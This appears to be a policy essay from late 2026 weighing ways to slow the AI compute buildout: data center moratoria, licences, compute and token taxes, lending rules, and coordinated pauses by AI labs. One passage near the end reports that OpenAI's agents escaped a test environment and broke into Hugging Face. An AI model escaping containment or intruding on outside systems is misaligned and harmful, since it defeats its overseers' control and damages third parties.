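A blocked project may also move elsewhere. Developers can choose among many states, some of which still compete for them with tax exemptions and other incentives. In Utah, for example, the commissioners of Box Elder County voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data center, more than twice the size of Manhattan, despite local protests. The Regulatory Review reports that local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth an estimated $156 billion in 2025, but that figure does not show how many went ahead elsewhere.

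Suppose the world's compute capacity would grow 2.6-fold in a year, and a state that would have received a tenth of the new capacity bans its share. If none of the blocked projects move, global capacity ends the year roughly 24 days behind where it would have been. If developers build four-fifths of the blocked capacity in other states within the year, the delay is about five days.

A national ban would have a much larger effect. The United States has received 72% of new capacity since 2022. If it would otherwise have kept that share, and none of the blocked capacity moved abroad, a complete freeze would put the world about seven months behind after one year. Frontier developers would lose less at first, because they could take capacity from other uses.

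Delay further reduces the effect of the weaker measures. A pause on permits lets projects that already have permits continue, and a large data center takes up to two years to build, so most of the capacity lost to New York's one-year pause would have opened after the pause ended. The federal bill would act sooner because it also stops construction.

### A blunt instrument with many supporters

Even a national moratorium would let companies keep training models at existing sites, and it would block construction for inference as well as for development. Companies short of capacity would decide what to cut. If most of them share Google's preference for frontier work over cloud revenue, a moratorium could hurt customers more than it slows research. It would also raise the value of the data centers that leading companies already own and make it harder for newcomers to build any.

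Former senators Saxby Chambliss and Kent Conrad argue in Roll Call's *Trump-Xi summit underscores risk of outright data center bans* (2026) that Congress should avoid a "misguided panic" to win the AI race against China. Mark McManus, who leads a union of plumbers and pipefitters, told Inside Climate News that New York's moratorium would only destroy good union jobs.

Supporters can reply that a moratorium is much easier to enforce than the alternatives. A hundred-megawatt construction site is hard to hide, and an inspector can see that work has stopped without knowing anything about AI. This advantage is smaller for upgrades, since a company can replace chips without changing the outside of a building.

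Moratoria are also popular, while caps on training runs are not known to be. In a Gallup poll published in May, more than 70% of Americans, including over 60% of Republicans, opposed building data centers in their area. A Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. A moratorium is a crude way to slow AI, but it may be more useful for that purpose than a precise measure that cannot pass.

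But this support rests largely on local grievances. Voters complain about electricity prices, water, noise and land use, and a developer can address many of these complaints by paying for its own power plants or choosing a remote site. WilmerHale observes that many moratoria end once a government has written permanent rules, which may matter more to developers than the pause. People who oppose a data center nearby may accept one in the desert, which would be just as useful for training. The coalition behind moratoria could therefore break up once the pace of AI is the only remaining reason to restrain the buildout.

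### How a licence would differ

A licence lets a company build or operate a data center if it meets certain conditions. Licences could apply to existing sites as well as new ones, and a regulator could revoke a licence if the operator broke the rules. A licence could also restrict inference less than development, which a moratorium cannot do.

Pennsylvania has come closest to such a system. Governor Josh Shapiro signed an executive order on 18 August that sets conditions for data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts. Developers must pay for all the power plants and grid upgrades their projects need, consult residents, save water, train local workers and use a growing share of clean energy. The state reviews projects that commit to these conditions while local authorities are still considering them. Other projects must wait for a state review until every local approval is complete.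 Either way, the state issues no permit until the local approvals are in place. McGuireWoods thinks this gives communities a veto and may amount to a moratorium in many of them.

None of these conditions covers how the chips are used. The Sanders bill has a similar gap. Its rules for data centers built after the moratorium cover utility bills, subsidies, jobs and the environment, but leave AI safety to the separate review of products.

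A licence meant to slow AI would need conditions of another kind. Everyone who operates a site above a set size would have to apply, including cloud companies that rent chips to developers. The threshold could be in megawatts for a simple rule, or in H100-equivalents for one that keeps up with better chips. Three sorts of condition could attach:

- Reporting would cover the number and type of chips, who rents them, and any large training run.
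- Security rules would protect chips and models from theft, so that a restricted model could not simply turn up at an unlicensed site.
- Limits on use could reserve a site for inference, require an inference-only retrofit, or restrict the share of its compute that goes to R&D.

The strictest proposed limits on data centers are in a draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would confine all but the smallest clusters to inspected facilities. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, also an international scheme, relies on a looser form of the same idea. The American measures of 2026 instead treat a data center as a large consumer of electricity and water.

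Conditions on how a data center is used would target frontier development more precisely than any moratorium, but they would be much harder to administer. A regulator would need technical staff and a way to inspect the site, and the hardware to limit a data center to inference is not ready. Developers who rent capacity could split their work among several operators, so the licensing authority would have to total each developer's use across operators.

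Licensing training would also change the legal basis. State moratoria rest on states' control over land use and environmental permits. A state licence that limited how much training companies could do would look more like an AI law than a building rule, and might lose the exemption from federal preemption that the Trump administration has proposed for data centers. A licence aimed at frontier AI would be more legally secure as a federal law, but Congress would have to pass it, and Congress has not yet finished even the electricity bill.

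## Would a tax on compute slow the buildout?

A tax lets a company build as much as it likes, as long as it pays. It is easier to administer than a licence with technical conditions, because authorities can tax things that companies already measure, such as equipment purchases and electricity. It also has a political advantage in the United States, because Congress can pass major tax laws by a simple majority, whereas most bills need a larger majority in the Senate (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). Democrats won both houses in November, so several new tax issues are up for debate in 2027, according to the Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* President Trump could veto any new tax, however.

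A high enough tax on compute would slow the buildout. But the taxes American lawmakers have passed or proposed so far would probably delay it by only a few weeks.

### What lawmakers want to tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) covers taxes on everything from data brokers to robotaxis. The ones that bear most directly on compute are those on chips, data center power, R&D compute and model output.

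A tax on chips raises the price of all new capacity. Ramzanali's options include a tax on computer equipment and a tariff on AI chips. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants to tax computing power and give the money directly to ordinary people, PYMNTS reports. The economist Simon Johnson thinks such a tax is worth considering as a way "to slow down automation," according to the Cato Institute (2026).

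Taxes on electricity have advanced furthest. Virginia began taxing data centers' electricity in July 2026. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a similar federal tax for sites above one megawatt and expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Senator Elizabeth Warren also favors taxing data centers' energy use. A fixed charge per kilowatt-hour has less effect as chips become more efficient. If compute per megawatt grows by 40% a year, the tax on each unit of compute falls by 29% a year.

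A token tax applies when a developer sells a model's output. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax the value of a company's tokens or its AI revenue, whichever is higher, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Casar wrote in The American Prospect that an AI tax should "slow down job loss" and pay for a jobs program. PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes bills, lists the starting rates.

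| Tax base | Proposal | Rate | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Virginia, in force until July 2028 | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | State revenue |
| Electricity | Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Housing, public lands, infrastructure |
| Data center receipts | Senator Ron Wyden | Low single-digit percentage | Help for workers and communities |
| Tokens | Casar | 2% at first, more if unemployment rises | Jobs |
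| R&D compute | felipecalerof | Rises with the amount used | Slower AI progress |

Only the last proposal, which comes from a blogger, is mainly intended to slow AI development. Wyden's plan explicitly is not. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) states that its measures "will not end data center development."

The goals of raising revenue and slowing AI also conflict. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI, as Gordon and Patel explain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. A legislature that comes to depend on the revenue may be reluctant to raise the rate enough to shrink the industry.

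### Taxes, caps and permits

Martin Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities* showed when a regulator who doesn't know what restraint will cost should fix the price, as a tax does, and when the quantity, as a cap does. With straight-line approximations, the advantage of a tax over a cap is:

σ²(c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here b is how fast the harm from one more unit of compute rises as the total grows, and c is how fast the cost of giving up one more unit rises as the restraint tightens. σ² is the regulator's uncertainty about that cost. A tax is better than a cap if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller.

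Job losses probably rise smoothly as compute grows. If another million chips does about as much harm as the last million, a tax set slightly too low allows slightly more harm, whereas a cap set too low could force companies to give up very valuable work. But if a catastrophe becomes possible above a certain level of compute, the harm from each additional chip rises very sharply near that level, and a small mistake in the tax rate could let a company cross it.

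The argument for a cap weakens if nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. If the threshold could lie anywhere within a thousandfold range, each additional unit of compute adds only a small chance of crossing it, and the expected harm rises smoothly. A cap on training runs is therefore most useful when tests can show that the threshold is near.

A government could also issue a fixed number of compute permits and let companies trade them, which would cap total compute and let the market set the price. Some governments already limit carbon emissions this way, which works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. Compute is different, as felipecalerof notes, because a FLOP used for frontier R&D carries more risk than one used by a startup.

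Suppose a government issues permits for 10 million H100-equivalents, and frontier developers hold 2 million of them for R&D. If they buy another 2 million from other companies, total capacity stays the same but frontier R&D compute doubles, which equals nine months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Trade could therefore increase the risk, because the companies willing to pay most may be the ones whose work is most dangerous. The government could require several permits for each chip used in frontier R&D, but then inspectors would have to know what every chip is used for.

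### The tax needed for a six-month delay

If capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, six months of growth multiplies it by 1.58. A six-month delay therefore leaves companies with 63% of the capacity they would have had, or 37% less. The tax needed to achieve this depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant and buyers bear the whole tax, the rate is:

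t = 2.5^(0.5 ÷ ε) − 1

| Elasticity | Tax needed for a six-month delay | Delay from a 58% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150% | 3 months |
| 1 | 58% | 6 months |
| 2 | 26% | 12 months |

A government that wanted a six-month delay and expected an elasticity of 1 would set the tax at 58%. If the true elasticity were 0.5, that tax would produce only half the delay. A cap at 63% of expected capacity would produce the full six months in either case, but it could cost companies as much as a 150% tax would.

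These would be very large taxes. Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee expect the biggest cloud companies to spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026. If the tax covered all of that spending, at an elasticity of 1 the companies would still spend $700 billion, including $257 billion in tax. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would spend $1.1 trillion, including $664 billion in tax, and get 37% less capacity.

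The delay would also build up gradually if the tax covered only new chips. At an elasticity of 1, a 58% tax would put total capacity about three months behind after one year and five months behind after two. The delay would level off at six months, and adding another six would require raising the tax to 150%. Capability would be delayed less than capacity. If methods improve threefold a year regardless of hardware, a six-month delay in capacity delays effective compute by less than three months.

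The true elasticity is poorly known, partly because no government has taxed compute at anything like these rates. Past prices don't help much, because models became more useful as compute became cheaper, so the data can't show how much of the surge in purchases was due to price. The response probably also differs between buyers. A developer afraid of losing to a rival may keep buying after a price rise that would stop a company from renting chips to sort its email.

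However, a company that already spends all the money it can raise has an elasticity of 1, because every dollar it pays in tax is a dollar it can't spend on chips. The largest builders are approaching that point as their spending overtakes their cash flow.

Assuming that buyers bear the whole tax also tends to overstate how much it would slow the buildout. When memory and packaging are scarce, factories sell every chip they can make, and the shortage keeps prices well above cost. Chip designers could then absorb a moderate tax by accepting lower profits, and companies would buy as many chips as before. The tax would reduce the number of chips sold only if it were large enough to make some production unprofitable or discourage investment in new factories.

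### Ending state tax exemptions

About 38 to 40 US states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026). Ending an exemption raises the price of servers and chips much as a new tax would, so it is the closest thing to a chip tax that governments have adopted.

Tax exemptions for data centers can take a substantial amount from a state budget. *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Texas gives up more than $1 billion a year. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, projects a cost of $3.3 billion, and Texas's Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the exemption, according to Ruddock. Washington's legislature has already ended its exemption for replacement servers, which the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. Governor Bob Ferguson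 now proposes to abolish the rest, which would raise another $25 million or more. Maine has repealed its exemption, and Ohio, Illinois and Arizona have suspended theirs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026).

*Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that these repeals could raise the cost of data centers by 7% or more. Even if every buyer in the world paid 7% more, the delay would be 27 days at an elasticity of 1 and 13 days at 0.5, according to the formula above.

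Virginia, the world's largest data center hub, kept its tax exemption for data centers until 2035 and taxed their electricity instead. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, the industry had long defended the exemption by threatening to move elsewhere, but the threat became less effective once other states began considering restrictions too. An H100 uses about 13,400 kilowatt-hours a year, including cooling, so the tax adds about $147 a year per chip. That is a little over 2% of the yearly hardware cost, assuming $31,000 per chip spread over five years.

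Virginia will also refund any revenue above $600 million a year. Data centers there would reach that limit at an average draw of 6.2 gigawatts, and they already had 11.3 gigawatts in operation at the end of 2025. Above the limit, building more doesn't increase the industry's total tax bill. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reasonably concludes that the state wanted to balance its budget rather than discourage construction.

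Wyden and Senator Mark Warner would also end bonus depreciation, a federal tax benefit that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they start using it. Warner's version would keep the deduction for data centers with a high rating for environmental design, according to the Tax Foundation (2026). Under the ordinary rules, companies deduct the cost of servers over six tax years. At a 7% discount rate, the delay costs them about 2% of the purchase price, but their first-year tax bill rises by about 17% of the price. For a company near its borrowing limit, the larger first-year bill could matter more.

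If every data center faced a 7% sales tax, Virginia's electricity charge, slower deductions and a 3% tax on receipts all at once, costs would rise by roughly 15%. At an elasticity of 1, that would delay the buildout by about eight weeks.

### Who would keep building anyway?

The richest developers could pay a moderate tax and continue, and they may be the ones the tax is meant to slow. Economists usually like taxes because they stop the least valuable activities while the most valuable continue. felipecalerof warns that this becomes a drawback if the companies willing to pay the most also create the most risk. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, told the Wall Street Journal that a general compute tax would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and could push AI development overseas.

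A tax on receipts has a similar bias. *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (Michel 2026) criticizes Wyden's plan for taxing receipts without deducting costs. A 3% tax would take all the profit of an operator with a 3% margin but only a tenth of the profit of one with a 30% margin. New cloud companies with thin margins might stop building while established ones kept building.

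felipecalerof's tax on R&D compute avoids some of these problems. It would start above a threshold that spares small companies, and the rate would rise as a developer used more, so the biggest research programs would face the highest price for each extra chip. But better methods and better products make R&D compute more valuable every year, and companies will pay more for it. The government would have to keep raising the rate to hold them back.

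A flat tax on token sales largely misses R&D, because a developer sells no tokens when its own agents write code or generate training data. The tax also makes serving customers less profitable, which gives a developer with a fixed number of chips a reason to move some to research. Lower sales would leave less money for future R&D, but a 2% tax would hardly reduce that funding.

In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose an even narrower tax. It would apply only to final consumption and exempt AI services that one business sells to another, to protect government revenue without discouraging investment in AI. They prefer tokens to FLOP as a tax base because a company that halved the computation behind each answer would also halve its FLOP tax. A FLOP tax has a related problem for someone who wants to slow AI, because it rewards companies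 for finding more efficient methods.

Wyden's plan would cover internal research better than a token tax, even though it is meant to raise revenue. A developer earns no revenue from experiments it runs in its own data center, so the plan would estimate the value of that computing from the cost of equipment, staff and power, plus a profit margin. The rule would apply to operators with more than, for example, $25 billion in data center assets, and to data centers that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. If Congress raised the rate from a few percent to 50% or more, the same rule could support a serious tax on frontier compute.

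A company can also avoid a token tax by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own hardware, since it then buys no tokens. Casar's bill would tax such a company if it used the model to cut workforce costs, but tax officials would have to establish why the company installed it. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find these users. felipecalerof thinks customers would switch to open-weight models if a tax on deployment rose too high, which limits how high it can be set.

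Since the best of these models are only months behind the frontier, that limit may be low. The switch would defeat a tax meant to protect jobs, because the free model could replace the same workers. It would do less to undermine an attempt to slow frontier development, since the leading developers would still lose customers whose revenue funds their next models. A tax on chips or electricity would also cover the company's own hardware if the company ran the model in a country that collected the tax.

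## Could rules on AI lending restrain the buildout?

Stricter lending rules would make it harder to borrow money for chips, rather than raising their price as a tax would. In 2026 the largest cloud companies began to borrow heavily for their data centers, and financial authorities began to worry that AI loans could go bad and damage banks and markets. Rules to limit this risk could slow data center construction as a side effect.

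### How companies pay for data centers

A company's simplest source of money is cash from its existing business. Strong cash flows limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow until this year, according to the US Federal Reserve report summarized in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). A hyperscaler that needs more money can sell bonds, usually at low interest because investors trust it to repay. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

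Many sites belong to developers that have weaker credit and depend on leases. A developer can set up a separate company to own the data center, and a hyperscaler signs a long lease on it. The developer then borrows against the promised rent, on better terms than it could get alone. Before the lease starts, the hyperscaler doesn't report it as debt. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that seven large technology companies have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet begun. They have also made more than $2 trillion of other commitments. Some are take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. Others guarantee that an asset will keep a certain value.

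The lender may be a bank, but it is increasingly a private credit fund, which lends investors' money directly to companies. Regulators supervise these funds much more loosely than they supervise banks.

Smaller cloud companies and some AI developers borrow against their chips. Because chips lose value quickly, the manufacturer may guarantee their resale value. If the borrower fails and the chips sell for less, the manufacturer covers the shortfall.

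Suppliers also invest in their own customers. For example, a chip maker or hyperscaler buys shares in an AI developer, and the developer commits to buying the supplier's chips or renting its computing capacity. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an International Monetary Fund (IMF) review of 14 such circular deals since 2023.

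| Source of money | Main users | Scale in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash | Hyperscalers | Covered their capital spending until about the third quarter |
| Bonds | Hyperscalers | Over $305 billion of new AI bonds this year |
| Leases not yet begun | Developers, which borrow against them | Over $1 trillion |
| Guarantees and purchase commitments | Developers, smaller cloud companies, suppliers | Over $2 trillion |
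| Circular deals | AI developers, smaller cloud companies | $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt, for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue |
| Private credit | Developers, smaller cloud companies | No reliable total |

The rows overlap because a lease and the loan it supports can both pay for the same building. Companies across the sector issued more than $680 billion of AI-related debt by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023.

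The share of the buildout financed by borrowing is harder to establish. The $305 billion of bonds would cover about 44% of the roughly $700 billion that Senate Democratic staff expect the biggest cloud companies to spend on data centers in 2026. The true share could be lower, because some bonds may replace old debt or pay for later construction, or higher, because the estimate leaves out leases and private loans. The Federal Reserve's figure of 31% is AI's share of this year's investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies, not the share of the buildout financed by debt.

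### Many warnings, few rules

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one market is now more likely to spread to others. The Bank puts hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at just over $4 trillion. Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that this figure covers six companies, including SpaceX, and is not a forecast of losses. The Bank also thinks AI's demand for capital may be raising interest rates for everyone else.

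In a more specific recommendation from the IMF, Vamvakidis and Wu call for limits on borrowing in AI and private credit, including special capital and concentration requirements for banks that lend to these sectors. But the IMF cannot impose such rules on banks.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, became more worried during 2026. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) rated the risks to financial stability as moderate. By June, the BIS was treating circular financing and poorly disclosed pledges of assets as systemic risks, according to *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026). The BIS's annual report warned that some borrowers may have pledged the same asset more than once, and that a sudden reassessment of risk could hurt credit markets as badly as the 2008 crisis did (张, *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌，或成全球金融体系最大风险之一*).

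In November the Federal Reserve devoted a section of its stability report to data center debt for the first time. It found that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities, but described the banking system as sound. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that opaque financing can make a sell-off worse because investors don't know who would bear the losses.

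These warnings don't oblige banks to refuse AI loans, and general banking rules have become looser. The Bank of England is reducing British banks' capital requirements, which could let them lend another £175 billion (Radar Digital, *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements*, 2026). In the United States, Barr objected in June that regulators' recent changes had weakened bank supervision (PYMNTS, *Fed's Barr Warns Bank Deregulation Threatens Financial Stability*, 2026). He feared that lower capital requirements could produce a "sugar high" of credit and excessive risk-taking (Campbell, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

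The IMF recommends its lending limits to protect the financial system, so any effect of such rules on the pace of AI would be incidental. The best-known plans to slow AI, such as those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI Futures Project, restrict chips and computation directly, and felipecalerof's list of ways to slow AI has no category for finance.

### Which borrowers each tool would reach

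**Higher capital requirements.** A bank must fund part of each loan with shareholders' money, which costs more than deposits. Suppose a regulator raises the requirement for AI loans from $10 to $20 per $100 lent. If shareholders expect a 12% return and the bank's other funding costs 5%, the bank has to charge 0.7 percentage points more. For a company that buys chips entirely with a five-year bank loan, an increase in the interest rate from 7% to 7.7% raises yearly payments by 1.9%. At an elasticity of 1, that would delay the buildout by about a week. The rule would mostly affect developers and smaller cloud companies, since hyperscalers can sell bonds directly to investors. It would also affect private credit funds that borrow from banks.

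**Limits on exposure to one borrower.** International standards limit a bank's exposure to a single borrower, or group of connected borrowers, to 25% of its core capital. A tighter limit could have a larger effect than a higher capital requirement, because a bank that reaches it cannot lend that borrower more at any interest rate. It would affect the few borrowers with the largest loans, but its effect would depend heavily on how regulators treat leases. If Oracle rents ten data centers from ten separate owners, a bank that lends to all ten owners is relying on Oracle's rent for repayment. A limit on a bank's lending to the whole AI sector, which the IMF's recommendation suggests, would be harder to avoid by setting up more companies. Borrowers could still turn to other banks or to the bond market.

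A stress test estimates a bank's losses in a severe recession or market crash. The Federal Reserve's annual test already covers the big banks' AI exposures. If the Fed added a deeper AI crash to its scenario, banks with many AI loans might have to hold more capital, which would affect the same borrowers as a direct capital requirement. Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November that its staff had begun to model AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment. In the IMF's adverse scenario, losses would push banks with 22% of global banking assets below regulatory limits.

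**Loan-to-value limits** would cap the size of a loan relative to the value of the chips that secure it, and would mainly affect smaller cloud companies and AI developers. A company with $20 million of its own can buy $100 million of chips if it may borrow 80% of the price, but only $40 million if it may borrow 50%. The whole market grows 2.5-fold a year, so this reduction is equivalent to one year of market growth. However, a supplier could make up the difference by buying shares in the company. Regulators would also have to decide whether to allow a larger loan when a manufacturer guarantees the chips' resale value.

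**Requiring disclosure of off-balance-sheet debt** would affect the hyperscalers, which rules for banks largely miss. They would have to publish details of their leases, guarantees and purchase commitments, including who pays if a project fails. Because disclosure forbids nothing, it would slow construction only if investors disliked what they learned and demanded higher returns. If Barr is right that opacity makes sell-offs worse, clearer accounts could instead make AI financing more stable and easier to obtain, which might speed construction.

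**Limits on insurers and private credit funds.** Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and business development companies (US funds that lend mainly to smaller businesses) hold much of the riskier debt from data center projects. Capping these holdings would affect developers whose projects banks consider too risky. Investors have already become more cautious. Blue Owl, Apollo and other large managers limited withdrawals from private credit funds earlier in the year, The New Arab reported. By November, more money was leaving business development companies than entering them, according to *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026). A strict cap could therefore do more to stop marginal projects than a similar rule for banks.

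### The autumn fall in AI shares

The stock market in late 2026 gave some indication of how companies respond when finance becomes harder to get. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible limits on data centers after the Democrats' election victory. Later that month, companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, though prices then partly recovered.

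Early evidence suggests that construction plans held up. After these falls, the Bank of England still expected AI businesses to need more finance in 2027 than in 2026. The companies' own budgets for 2027 will be better evidence than this forecast.

Even if those budgets don't shrink, the episode is a weak test of lending rules. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, but it doesn't directly raise the interest rate on bonds. Companies have also signed leases and purchase contracts they can't easily cancel, so a few bad weeks can hardly change what they build next year.

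Interest rates provide a somewhat better test. Yields on US government bonds had risen significantly by late October, and the extra interest that investment-grade companies pay above those yields had barely changed, so borrowing had become more expensive. AI companies still issued about five times as much debt in ten months as in all of 2023. This suggests that the small increase in borrowing costs that a capital requirement might cause would not deter many companies. It doesn't prove that interest rates have no effect, because demand for compute was growing too.

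### Who could keep building?

If hyperscalers could no longer sell bonds and found no other money, the rough estimate above implies that they would lose about 44% of their 2026 data center budget, which equals seven or eight months of growth. The delay in total capacity would build up gradually, as with a tax on new chips. A restriction on their bonds could achieve little more than this, and no financial authority has suggested anything so severe. In practice, the companies could cut dividends, sell shares or lease more buildings from others.

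Lending rules would affect frontier developers unevenly. Google can pay for much of its construction from its other businesses, while developers such as OpenAI rely heavily on computing capacity that other companies borrow to build. Tighter credit might therefore do more to change which developer leads than to slow frontier AI. Smaller cloud companies would suffer most, although many of their customers don't train frontier models.

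Money can also come from abroad. A US rule binds US banks, but a developer could still build a data center in Texas by borrowing from a Japanese insurer or selling shares to a Gulf state's investment fund. Closing this gap would require similar rules in the main financial centers, covering bonds and private funds as well as bank loans.

Financial regulators may also lack the authority to slow AI deliberately. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) says that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee exists primarily to reduce risks to the financial system and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. The committee would exceed that role if it restricted safe loans because it thought AI was advancing too fast. A legislature could give regulators a new mandate, but a legislature willing to do that could also limit compute directly.

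Successful financial regulation might even prolong the buildout. The BIS warns that a sudden loss of funding could turn the boom into a long investment slump, which would restrain construction far more than a capital requirement would. Rules that prevented such a crash would keep money flowing to data centers. But chips already installed would survive a crash. Lenders would sell the ones they seized, and the developers with the most cash could buy them cheaply.

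## Can AI companies lawfully agree to build less?

The companies that pay for the buildout could slow it by agreeing to build less, without waiting for a tax or a banking rule. In 2026 several of their leaders asked for a way to slow down together. Such an agreement would be hard to keep, because each company gains by building while the others hold back. It might also be illegal, because competition law forbids most agreements between rivals to restrict output.

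### Why each company keeps building

Suppose two equally large companies, A and B, each choose between restraint and building at full speed. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, in arbitrary units that combine profit and safety.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both companies prefer joint restraint to a race. But each gets one unit more by building, whatever the other does. If each decides alone, both build, and each gets 2 units instead of 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the leading AI developers.

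An appeal to conscience doesn't change the payoffs. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed its letter. No laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

Repetition can help. Suppose the companies face the same choice every quarter, and each restrains until it catches the other building, after which both build forever. A cheat then earns 4 until its rival responds and 2 from then on, while an honest company keeps earning 3. Honesty pays if:

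δᵏ ≥ (4 − 3) ÷ (4 − 2) = ½

δ is the value a company places on next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's, and k is the number of quarters before the rival notices and responds. With δ at 0.9, the agreement holds if the response comes within six quarters. With δ at 0.7, it has to come within one. A company that expects self-improving AI to give the leader a permanent advantage would have a low δ, because it might win before any punishment arrived. Fast monitoring therefore matters most when the companies think the race is nearly over.

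A rival outside the agreement makes restraint less attractive because it can take customers from both members. If its presence lowers the payoff from joint restraint from 3 to 2.5 and changes nothing else, the ½ in the formula becomes ¾, and even patient companies with a δ of 0.9 must respond within two quarters. If the payoff falls below 2, both members would rather race, and monitoring cannot sustain the agreement.

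### What the companies proposed in 2026

Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Employees of several competitors then took up the idea. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July, argues that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that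 its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Amodei's reasons were that AI plays a growing role in building its successors and that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two of work on making AI systems behave as intended, known as alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

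Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledges that parts of the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) also lists Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as a supporter.

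President Trump preferred self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the companies agreed to four levels of checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called self-regulation by big technology companies a "proven failure" and urged Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

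Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block dangerous training or releases. The law would also impose a "waiting period", at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

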